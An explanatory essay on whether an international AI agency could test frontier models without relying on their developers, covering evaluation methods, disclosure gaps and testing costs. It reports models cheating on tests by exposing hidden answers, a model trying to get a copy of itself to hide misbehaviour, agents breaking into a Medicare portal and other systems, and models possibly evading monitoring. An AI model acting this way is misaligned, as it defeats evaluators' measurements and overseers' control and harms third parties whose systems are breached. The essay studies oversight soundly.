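# Can an international AI agency judge frontier models without depending on the companies that build them?

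## What would an international AI agency have to judge, and what would it need?

An international AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental body that would set standards for the most advanced AI systems, test them or verify what their makers report about them. No such agency exists yet, but several governments run national counterparts, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Many plans for an international one borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but an AI model is software on a company's machines. To judge it, an outsider needs computing power, access to the model and skilled testers, most of which the company and its home government control.

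### Who has proposed an agency, and for what

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal at the United Nations in New York. Stubb's office published the text as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks", and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*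 (2026).

By 20 November the list had grown to 32 states and the Commission, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The states that stayed away matter more for an agency's prospects. The day after the launch, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India among the missing, and the laboratories behind most of the leading models are in the United States and China. The text is not legally binding, founds no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports.

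UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea of an institution on the day of the launch, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Two months later, on 23 November, he asked for something looser at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He called on states to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", which would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted the framework within a year, backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He did not say that a new agency should provide that oversight. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said before the summit that the framework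 would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Gill told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that he hoped for comparable evaluations and stronger national testing capacity. The summit ended with a political appeal but no firm funding, shared regional computing was only a proposal, and no commitment from Washington or Beijing had surfaced, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

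Scholars have described an agency's tasks in more detail than diplomats have. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) traces the idea of an "IAEA for AI" to mid-2023, when academics, companies, the Pope and Guterres suggested it. Belfield's version would have the same three main tasks as the nuclear agency: developing safeguard standards, monitoring and inspecting, and promoting research and shared access to the technology. It would grow out of cooperation among the national AI institutes and start small, as the IAEA did when its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

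A rival plan, published by Robert Trager and colleagues in 2023, would have an international organisation certify countries, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. Belfield's agency would inspect companies and data centres directly. He calls the difference a spectrum, but an agency that certifies countries would rely on each government's account of its own companies, while one that inspects companies would need access to their models.

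Others doubt that any new treaty body is feasible soon. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review some of these objections in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, including great-power rivalry and slow ratification. But they favour a treaty under which an international network of national AI institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

### What it takes to answer one question

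In Bridgetown, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said yes when asked whether an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in her country. Before any such attack, an agency would have to judge whether the model could carry one out.

The agency would judge frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so the models that qualify would change as newer ones arrive. A model consists of weights, the many numbers adjusted during training to make its outputs useful. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model without the company's help. Models read and write text in tokens, chunks about the size of a short word or part of a longer one, and each token uses a little computing power, or compute.

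To find out whether the model could rob the bank, testers run an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. They might copy a bank's network onto isolated machines, hide a file in it, tell the model to fetch the file, and then count how often it succeeds. Suppose one team gives the model a single plain instruction and ten attempts, and it fails every time. A second team gives the same model hacking software and better instructions, lets it work ten times as long, and runs a hundred attempts. The model gets the file in six.

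Both teams have reported truthfully. They differ in elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. Luck also plays a part. Even with the second team's methods, ten attempts would probably have turned up nothing, because a model that succeeds 6% of the time has a 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%, chance of failing ten times in a row. The second team's test also uses roughly a hundred times as many tokens as the first team's.

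For this reason, showing that a model cannot do something is harder than it sounds. Scholefield and colleagues report an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is very different from helping a novice build a weapon. The bank example shows that a failure is reassuring only if the testers tried hard. The UK AI Security Institute has said, in a passage the review quotes, that evaluations cannot at present certify a system as safe. An agency that issued safety certificates based on such tests would be promising too much, whoever ran the tests.

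So a judgement needs compute, access to the model and evaluation capacity. The compute is for running the hundred attempts. The access may need to include a version without the filters that make the model refuse to hack. Evaluation capacity means people who can build a convincing bank network, get the best out of the model and recognise a near miss. Many countries cannot test models that others have developed, as Gill said before the summit. An overseer is technically dependent on a company or its government if it cannot reach or check a finding without resources that either can withhold.

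### Five kinds of claim

An agency would have to judge more than capability, though capability gets most of the attention. Capability matters especially for the September appeal, because a body that convenes states when a model crosses a capability threshold needs somebody to establish that the model has crossed it. Most of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review avoid this difficulty by setting the threshold in training compute, at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A government can know a model's training compute before the model exists, whereas capabilities are often discovered only after training or even after release, as Belfield points out. But compute is a rough proxy for risk, and the risk that a given amount of compute indicates changes as training methods become more efficient.

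A company may concede that its model could hack into a bank but maintain that its safeguards prevent customers from making it do so. They are the training that makes the model refuse, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the monitoring of suspicious accounts. To judge these safeguards, testers have to try to get past them as a determined attacker would. The agency also has to judge how well the company protects the model's weights, because a thief who copies them can remove the refusals.

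The agency would also have to judge how the model behaves when nobody wants it to do harm, such as whether it would stay within the bank's accounts when told to audit them. The signatories of the September appeal had this sort of failure in mind when they wrote that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Such behaviour is hard to test because a model's recognition that it is in a test, called evaluation awareness, can change what it does. Good conduct in the copied bank may therefore not carry over to a real one.

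A developer can also use a model for its own research and coding before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. This internal use is a separate matter from public use, and the September appeal, which asks for testing before deployment, leaves it largely uncovered if "deployment" means public release. The evidence of internal use is in logs, staff permissions and emergency procedures. Scholefield and colleagues describe how the IAEA assesses something comparable, the safety culture of a nuclear plant, by reviewing documents on site and interviewing staff.

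The last kind of claim is about training itself: how much compute the company used, on what data, with what rewards, and whether the test questions had leaked into the data. Belfield points out that a large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, and that inspectors can look for both. This is his answer to critics who object that an agency cannot inspect intangible software as it inspects uranium. One scheme he cites would send cryptographic challenges to random chips in a data centre and treat a late reply as a sign that the chip may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work. This is a good answer for the size of a training run but does little for the other four kinds of claim, since a chip count doesn't show, for example, whether the resulting model will break into a bank.

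### A ladder of dependence

An agency could check such claims in five ways. Each generally leaves the company less room to shape the evidence than the one before it, but the company always has some.

1. **Reading the company's report.** The agency has the company's results and nothing else. The company has chosen which tests to run, how hard to elicit, which results to include and how to word the conclusion, so it could report the ten failed attempts on the bank in good faith. The agency is not quite helpless here. Belfield treats it as the easiest form of monitoring to check that companies have published what they promised, and to compare their documents with the law, with each other and with the findings of independent auditors.

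2. **Checking a sample of the report.** The agency draws some of the reported tests at random and repeats them, or goes through the raw logs. A re-run check of this kind can expose a wrong number. It cannot expose a missing test, since a sample from the report contains only what the company put in. The company also supplies the test materials, and the agency has to believe that the model it re-tests is the version in the report.

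3. **Testing on the company's servers.** The agency writes its own tests, sends them to the model over a network and reads the answers. If it can do nothing more, it has black-box access. The company no longer picks the questions. It does decide which version of the model answers them, which filters stay on, how many tokens the agency may use and when the access ends. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, its staff may also be able to read the agency's questions, which spoils them for the next model.

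4. **Testing inside the company.** In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work within the developer with access like that of its employees. They can talk to staff and may see internal logs and training records. They may also have white-box access, which allows them to inspect or alter the model's internal workings. The machines still belong to the company, which decides what the visitors see, writes the confidentiality terms and can end the arrangement. Those terms could settle how much the evaluators may pass on to the agency's member states, which is a serious matter for a body whose purpose is to reassure governments about each other.

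5. **Testing the weights on hardware the agency controls.** Here the agency can run the model in private, as often as its budget allows, and retrain it to see what it can be made to do. The company could still hand over weights that differ from the ones it sells or uses itself. It could leave out the software and tools that make the model more capable in practice, or the knowledge of how to get the best from it. And the next model requires a new handover, which the company can refuse and its government can forbid.

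At the top of the ladder, where an agency runs a copy of the weights in its own data centre, it is in a very strong position to judge capability, because it can elicit as hard as it likes with nobody watching. It is less well placed to judge safeguards. Filters and account monitoring run on the company's servers, so the agency has to attack them there. The weights also contain no record of how the company's staff use the model, and only faint traces of how the company trained it. Evaluators inside the company can see far more of that internal use. An agency that spent its whole budget on hardware would still depend on company reports for some of the most important questions.

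An agency that held the weights of several companies' models would be a more attractive target for theft than any one of those companies, and a company could reasonably ask how well the agency would guard its weights before handing them over. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company yet met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company can probably thwart criminal syndicates or insiders.

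Scholefield and colleagues cite a warning from Marta Ziosi and others that national AI institutes may be limited to models from their own jurisdiction when an evaluation requires deep access and security clearance. The institutes would then have to accept each other's results. An international agency has no jurisdiction of its own, so to test inside a company or on a copy of the weights, it would need the consent of the government of the country where the developer is based. For the leading models, that mainly means the United States and China.

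## What do developers know about their models that an agency does not?

By the time a developer announces a new model, its staff have usually worked on it for months. They know which tests they ran and which they dropped, how hard they pushed the model, and what went wrong. An agency would know only what they told it and what it could find out for itself. Economists call this gap an information asymmetry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment written for governments, treats it as a separate problem from the gaps in the science, one that would remain even if researchers closed those gaps.

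### Hidden facts and hidden conduct

Hidden facts are already true when the agency asks, and the company could look them up. The second team's success at the copied bank is a hidden fact if the company reports only the first team's failures. So is the existence of a stronger, unreleased model, or of a log showing that an agent got out of its test environment. Hidden conduct is what the company's people do from day to day, such as whether anyone reads the alert when a customer's account starts probing a bank's network, or whether researchers switch off the filters for their own work.

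An agency can uncover a hidden fact by demanding the record and punishing the company if the record turns out to be false. Conduct is harder to check, since a company can run its safeguards well during an inspection and stop the day after. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes how the company detects and investigates safety incidents and reports them to outsiders, but a reader has to take on trust that the staff follow these procedures.

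Once a model is on sale, customers complain about it and researchers probe it, so a regulator can learn about it even if the company keeps quiet. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that models used only inside a company produce no such signals. The paper also describes a circular problem. A regulator may need to know a model's training compute, capabilities or uses to establish that the law covers it, but it cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does not require developers to register, so the state has to work out for itself whom the law covers.

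Developers don't know everything about their models either. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that even a company's own tests can miss what a model can do. An agency that assumes the company has the answer will sometimes be wrong, and no disclosure rule can make a company report what nobody knows.

### What a system card contains and leaves out

Companies often publish a system card alongside a new model. It usually contains test scores, a description of the safeguards, the company's view on whether the model has crossed one of its own danger thresholds, and sometimes a summary of what outside testers found. It can give little detail about how the company got its results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that readers of public documents can rarely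 tell the precise conditions of a test, whether its conclusions hold more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

A company that wanted outsiders to check its results could give them much more. The fullest level of disclosure in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes the complete internal evaluation reports, the transcripts of attempts to break the safeguards, and the company's analysis of how well those safeguards work. With transcripts, evaluators could spot a faulty method or a misleading result. Transcripts can contain dangerous instructions, so companies have a decent reason not to publish them, but they could redact the worst parts or restrict who reads them.

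Better reporting forms would help only up to a point. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a scheme that gathers published test results into a common format and scores how complete the reporting is. The paper warns that a test can score well even when its developers leave out information that exists only in their process records. Those records would include abandoned runs and changes of plan.

Outside testers see more than the public does, but usually only for a short time. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. In four days a tester may not get much further than the first team at the bank, which used plain instructions and made ten attempts.

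### One model, several scores

Even a full set of test results doesn't establish what a model can do, because somebody has to choose how to count them. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's usual suite of software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

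METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but left too little data on several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. By the first estimate, GPT-5.6 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

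Suppose an international agreement obliged states to convene when a model's time horizon passed 50 hours. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol had passed that threshold would depend on a rule about how to score cheating, which the diplomats had probably never discussed. It isn't obvious which rule is right. A model that steals the answer hasn't done the task, but if the worry is that it might break into a bank, stealing the answer is some evidence that it would. Although METR had its own tests, it relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

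METR published all three figures. If a company had run the same tests in-house and published 11.3 hours without a footnote, readers could not have known that it had chosen among several figures.

In September the dispute was over the software used to test models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out, and the nonprofit ARC Prize uses it to compare models. Each model plays through a harness, software that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that let it use OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize reported both scores on the same day, and the higher one cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Even with its reasoning effort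 set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features, well above its best result without them.

ARC Prize defends both figures on the grounds that they measure different things. The standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, and the other shows what a model can do with the tools its maker built for it. Readers soon lost this distinction. The comparison that spread put Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

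OpenAI had found the effect two months earlier, as it reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff were puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, so they looked at its games. They noticed that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When the staff kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

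For a danger test, the higher figure is usually the one that matters, because an attacker will use whatever settings work best. But to get that figure, ARC Prize had to carry forward a record of Astra's reasoning that it could not read, which left the tester more dependent on OpenAI.

### An invented example of selective reporting

In a made-up example, a model has a dangerous ability, and its developer tests for it with five set-ups, each with its own tools, instructions and scoring rules. Each set-up has an independent 30% chance of showing the ability. If the developer reports all five results, the chance that at least one shows it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If it reports one result chosen at random, the chance is 30%. If it reports only the most reassuring result, the ability appears in the report only if all five set-ups showed it, and the chance of that is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%.

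The agency doesn't know whether the model has the ability and starts by assuming a 50% chance that it does. It also knows that a model without the ability never shows it. The table gives the probability the agency should assign to the model having the ability after a report in which nothing dangerous appears.

| What the developer reports | Chance that the report shows the ability | Agency's estimate that the model has the ability, after a clean report |
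|---|---|---|
| All five set-ups | 83% | 14% |
| One set-up, chosen at random | 30% | 41% |
| Only the most reassuring set-up | 0.24% | 49.9% |

An agency that sees only the most reassuring result learns almost nothing, even though the report is true. It would be too confident if it treated that result as randomly chosen, and far too confident if it treated it as the full set of results.

The five set-ups in the example are independent, which makes the differences between the ways of reporting larger than in most real cases. Set-ups built by one team share tools and blind spots, so they tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case where they always agree, all three ways of reporting show the ability 30% of the time, and the developer gains nothing by choosing among them. An honest developer can also pick the most reassuring set-up without intending to, if it keeps fixing its test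 while the results look alarming and stops when they look sensible.

### The Medicare portal

In September 2026 the Australian government learned from OpenAI that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the breach using emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one federal health body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public files and left a small test file on the server.

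OpenAI's security team had a record of the incident by 12 August. The company found it while reviewing past runs after news that its agents had hacked the US technology firm Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). On 10 September it emailed a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, keeps for tip-offs from the public. The email came 84 days after the access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the access for about the first 55 days, and the company then knew about it for 29 days before the government did.

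The government lost time as well. Its staff opened the email a day and a half after it arrived, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only on 19 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay but also said investigators would ask why government systems had missed the breach. On 16 September, OpenAI had published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six incident reports. Tom's Hardware notes that the Australian case was not among them, apparently because the framework puts incidents that affect third parties on a "Slow Track".

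A duty to report at once would have shortened the 29 days. It would not have shortened the 55, because OpenAI had the logs but had not yet gone through them. That delay is closer to hidden conduct than to a hidden fact, since it depended on how closely OpenAI watched its own agents. The Australians were better placed than most overseers would be, because they could compare OpenAI's account of what the agent did with their own server logs, and Information Age reports that they did. If an agent misbehaved entirely inside OpenAI's network, an agency would have only OpenAI's logs.

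On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had learned that it was better to inform "even with partial information", and that it would now notify affected parties immediately, according to The Straits Times. If OpenAI reports nothing, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it is keeping that promise.

### How far can an agency trust self-reports?

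According to the economic research summarised in *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), sellers who choose what to disclose have reason to pick the flattering facts, delay the bad ones or bury them in detail. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), which examines what vendors report about their products when governments vet them, cites evidence that voluntary industry disclosures tend to be selective and risk-averse. It hypothesises that the same limits may apply wherever AI companies answer open-ended questions about their systems. The worked example shows why selective disclosure would give the agency a systematically more favourable picture than the facts support, even if no company ever lied.

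Economists have long argued that buyers can push sellers to disclose quality by assuming the worst of those who stay silent, an effect they call unravelling. The seller with the best product speaks up, which lowers the average quality of those still silent, so the next best speaks up too, and so on until only the worst have a reason to keep quiet. An agency could likewise treat every gap in a report as bad news, but only if it can see the gap. If it asks for the results of five named tests and gets four, it has reason to suspect that the missing result is bad. But if a developer runs five tests without the agency's knowledge and reports only one clean result, the agency can't tell that anything is missing.

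Barnett and Thiergart's proposal would make some gaps visible. Developers would have to publish the assumptions behind their tests, for example that the tests elicited the model's full ability, and justify them to outside experts. If the justification fell short, regulators could halt development. Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions cannot be justified well at present, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would stop much frontier work. Requiring developers to publish their assumptions seems worthwhile even without the power to halt development.

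The companies do publish unfavourable results. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and METR was able to report them. METR took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI's monitoring works and that the company shares what it finds. Without OpenAI's email, the Australian government might still not know about the portal. An agency would be right to believe a company's admissions more readily than its reassurances, though a high score for hacking or science can also serve as advertising.

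A company's admissions don't show how much it hasn't admitted, though, and sometimes outsiders find out. On 4 September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German software wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. The company seems to have regarded the episode as a research finding and the Hugging Face attack as a security incident. That distinction is reasonable, but OpenAI drew it itself, and the public heard about the wiki only because the posts were on somebody else's site.

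OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to review and approve METR's report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and that the understanding was that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. It also says that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest of four levels of assurance. They say auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and that the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate models and might gain from more auditing, but METR's own caveats also suggest that current evaluations provide limited assurance.

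Legal liability is another reason to trust what companies report. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers may disclose selectively, but argues that this is harder to keep up when a company's model card has to agree with its usage policy and licence. That paper is about models whose weights anyone can download, so outsiders can test the claims themselves, which they can't do with a closed model. Companies also face more liability for reporting a false figure than for leaving out a test, and fear of a lawsuit may be one more reason to leave it out.

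Reporting deadlines don't guarantee prompt reports either. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after discovering it, according to The Next Web. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that, after the wiki story broke, OpenAI nevertheless maintained that the industry had no clear standard for reporting this kind of misbehaviour. The code may not have covered an internal agent's break-in in Australia, but the 29-day delay was much longer than the five days it allows for serious breaches.

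Good evidence supports the claim that developers know their models best. If ARC-AGI-3 had been a hacking test, an agency working alone with the official harness would have found about a third of the ability that OpenAI's staff got out of GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers therefore need the developer's knowledge, but they can use it without letting the developer write the verdict. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its tools, a version of the model without safeguards and access to the model's raw reasoning, and METR then drew its own conclusions.

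That arrangement works for testing capability, where a tester can try the developer's advice and see whether the score goes up. It works less well for judging how the model behaves inside the company. METR expects that a later model might show fewer bad tendencies because it had learned to avoid the monitoring, and says no ordinary pre-release test could rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

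## How much computing power does an independent test take?

Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. To train a frontier model, a company runs thousands of chips for weeks or months while it adjusts the weights. A tester usually doesn't change the weights and needs only enough computing power for the tokens that the model reads and writes, so an agency could test a developer's model without data centres on the developer's scale.

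*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave each model five attempts at each task in a set of 71 hacking tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. That makes 355 attempts and at most 17.75 billion tokens per model. If a model performs a trillion operations per token, which is a guess because companies rarely publish the figure, the test takes at most about 1.8 × 10²² operations. California's SB 53 covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, over 5,000 times as many.

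An agency would need computing power on the developer's scale only if it wanted to repeat the training. It might want to, because a claim about training, such as that the company left out a certain kind of data, is hard to confirm from the finished model. But a full repeat would take about as much computing power as the original, and the agency would also need the company's data and code. Even small training runs can take a lot of computing power. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the example of The Well, a collection of physics simulations that researchers use to compare model designs. Each new design has to be trained before it can be scored, which takes about 960 hours on an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips.

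### What a test costs

The computing cost of a test is

tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token.

With the 50-million-token limit, an attempt at one of AISI's hacking tasks cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular. If the average attempt used all 50 million tokens, $10 is 20 cents per million. Many attempts probably stopped sooner, so the real price per token was probably higher. The price is low partly because an agent re-reads its own history at every step, and companies charge much less for text the model has just read. For the full set of tasks, the formula gives 71 × 5 × 50 million × $0.20 per million, or $3,550.

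The table applies the formula to a few other tests, at $10 per hacking attempt and $300 per attempt at a hard mathematics problem. The $300 is the spending limit in a test described below.

| Test | Tasks | Attempts per task | Cost per attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks, average cost | 71 | 5 | $10 | $3,550 |
| Hacking tasks, highest cost | 71 | 5 | $60 | $21,300 |
| Mathematics problems, one try each | 68 | 1 | $300 | $20,400 |
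| Hacking tasks, many tries | 71 | 299 | $10 | $212,290 |
| Mathematics problems, many tries | 68 | 299 | $300 | $6,099,600 |

These totals could easily be off by several times. AISI's $10 comes from models released up to November 2025, and newer ones can cost more per token. The cost also depends on the tester's own software. Hugging Face cites a $22,000 comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how the testers set up the agent. It also cites a leaderboard that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, less than $2 each, while a single pass through one set of questions with a frontier model could cost $2,829 before discounts for repeated text.

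The formula also leaves out labour, which may cost more than the tokens. Someone has to build the bank's network and read the logs to see whether the model failed or the test broke. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of unsolved mathematics problems. The collection's main expense is paying mathematicians to write the problems and the programs that check the answers.

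### What repeated failure proves

The table's jump from five attempts to 299 comes from the arithmetic of failure. Suppose a model's true chance of robbing the bank in any one attempt is p. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n failures and no successes can ask how large p could be before such a run of failures became implausible, which by convention means a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

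p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of n attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n for large n, so cutting the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many attempts.

| Failed attempts, no successes | Success rate could still be as high as | Cost at $10 an attempt | Cost at $300 an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $50 | $1,500 |
| 10 | 26% | $100 | $3,000 |
| 100 | 3% | $1,000 | $30,000 |
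| 299 | 1% | $2,990 | $89,700 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | $29,950 | $898,500 |

The first team at the bank had ten failures, which ruled out only success rates above 26%. AISI uses five attempts, which is enough to compare models across a whole set of tasks but too few to learn much about any single task that a model never solves.

Whether a bound of 1% is low enough depends partly on what each attempt costs. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker can expect to spend $1,000 per successful robbery, provided that the failures don't give him away. Irregular calls this the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If every attempt in a test fails, the tester can be 95% confident that the attacker's expected cost per success is at least about a third of what the tester spent. To show that a robbery would cost at least $1 million, a tester therefore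 has to spend about $3 million on failed attempts.

Proving that a model can do something is much cheaper, because the tester can stop at the first success. A model that succeeds 6% of the time needs about 17 attempts on average, which comes to $170 if each attempt costs $10.

The bound assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker uses the tester's methods. It accounts for chance but not for weak elicitation, so a tester who runs a poor set-up 299 times learns only how well that set-up works.

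### Larger budgets, different findings

Until late 2025, evaluators could reasonably assume that a failing agent would still fail if it ran longer. AISI and Irregular found that newer models make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as a typical test allowed. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the tokens added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so steady gains require exponentially more tokens.

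AISI also measured how the token budget affects a model's time horizon, using hacking tasks and an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. *More compute, more capability* reports that the estimate for the best models rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. AISI had earlier put the longest task in its set at 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure seems to rest partly on extrapolation. The trend in time horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget. A treaty threshold stated as a time horizon would need to specify a token budget, as well as the rule about cheating that METR's results made necessary.

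More attempts can't make up for attempts that are too short. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On that evidence, an agency that gave a model 299 attempts of 2.5 million tokens each would have seen 299 failures and reported a success rate below 1%, after using about 750 million tokens. A single attempt of 30 million tokens would have used 4% as many and might have succeeded.

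Longer tasks seem to need more tokens. AISI compared hacking tasks with software tasks from METR and found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. At 20 cents to $1.20 per million, a billion tokens would cost $200 to $1,200. At a billion tokens per attempt, 299 failed attempts at one week-long task would cost roughly $60,000 to $360,000. AISI warns that individual tasks vary a lot around this trend and that newer models may need fewer tokens.

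Extra tokens don't always help. McFadyen and colleagues tested models on seven sets of tasks and found large gains in hacking and mathematics but little on medical questions, where every model levelled off within the usual token budget. AISI suspects that agents benefit most when they can check their own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. That makes hacking one of the worst subjects for limiting tokens. Extra tokens also help little when a test is too easy. AISI found that two recent models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on its longest hacking tasks even with the 2.5-million-token limit. At that point an agency needs harder tasks more than it needs computing power.

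### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

In September 2026 Epoch AI released a test of 68 unsolved problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős and chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. The scoring leaves little room for dispute, because a model scores only if it writes a proof or disproof that a checking program accepts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each with one attempt per problem and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the others solved none.

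Epoch then let Astra try again with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. That is about $10,000 for each of the first two problems solved and about $67,000 for each of the other three. Astra solved two of the problems on every attempt (six of six and four of four), but it solved two others only once in three attempts each. An evaluator who had tried each of those two once would probably have reported a failure.

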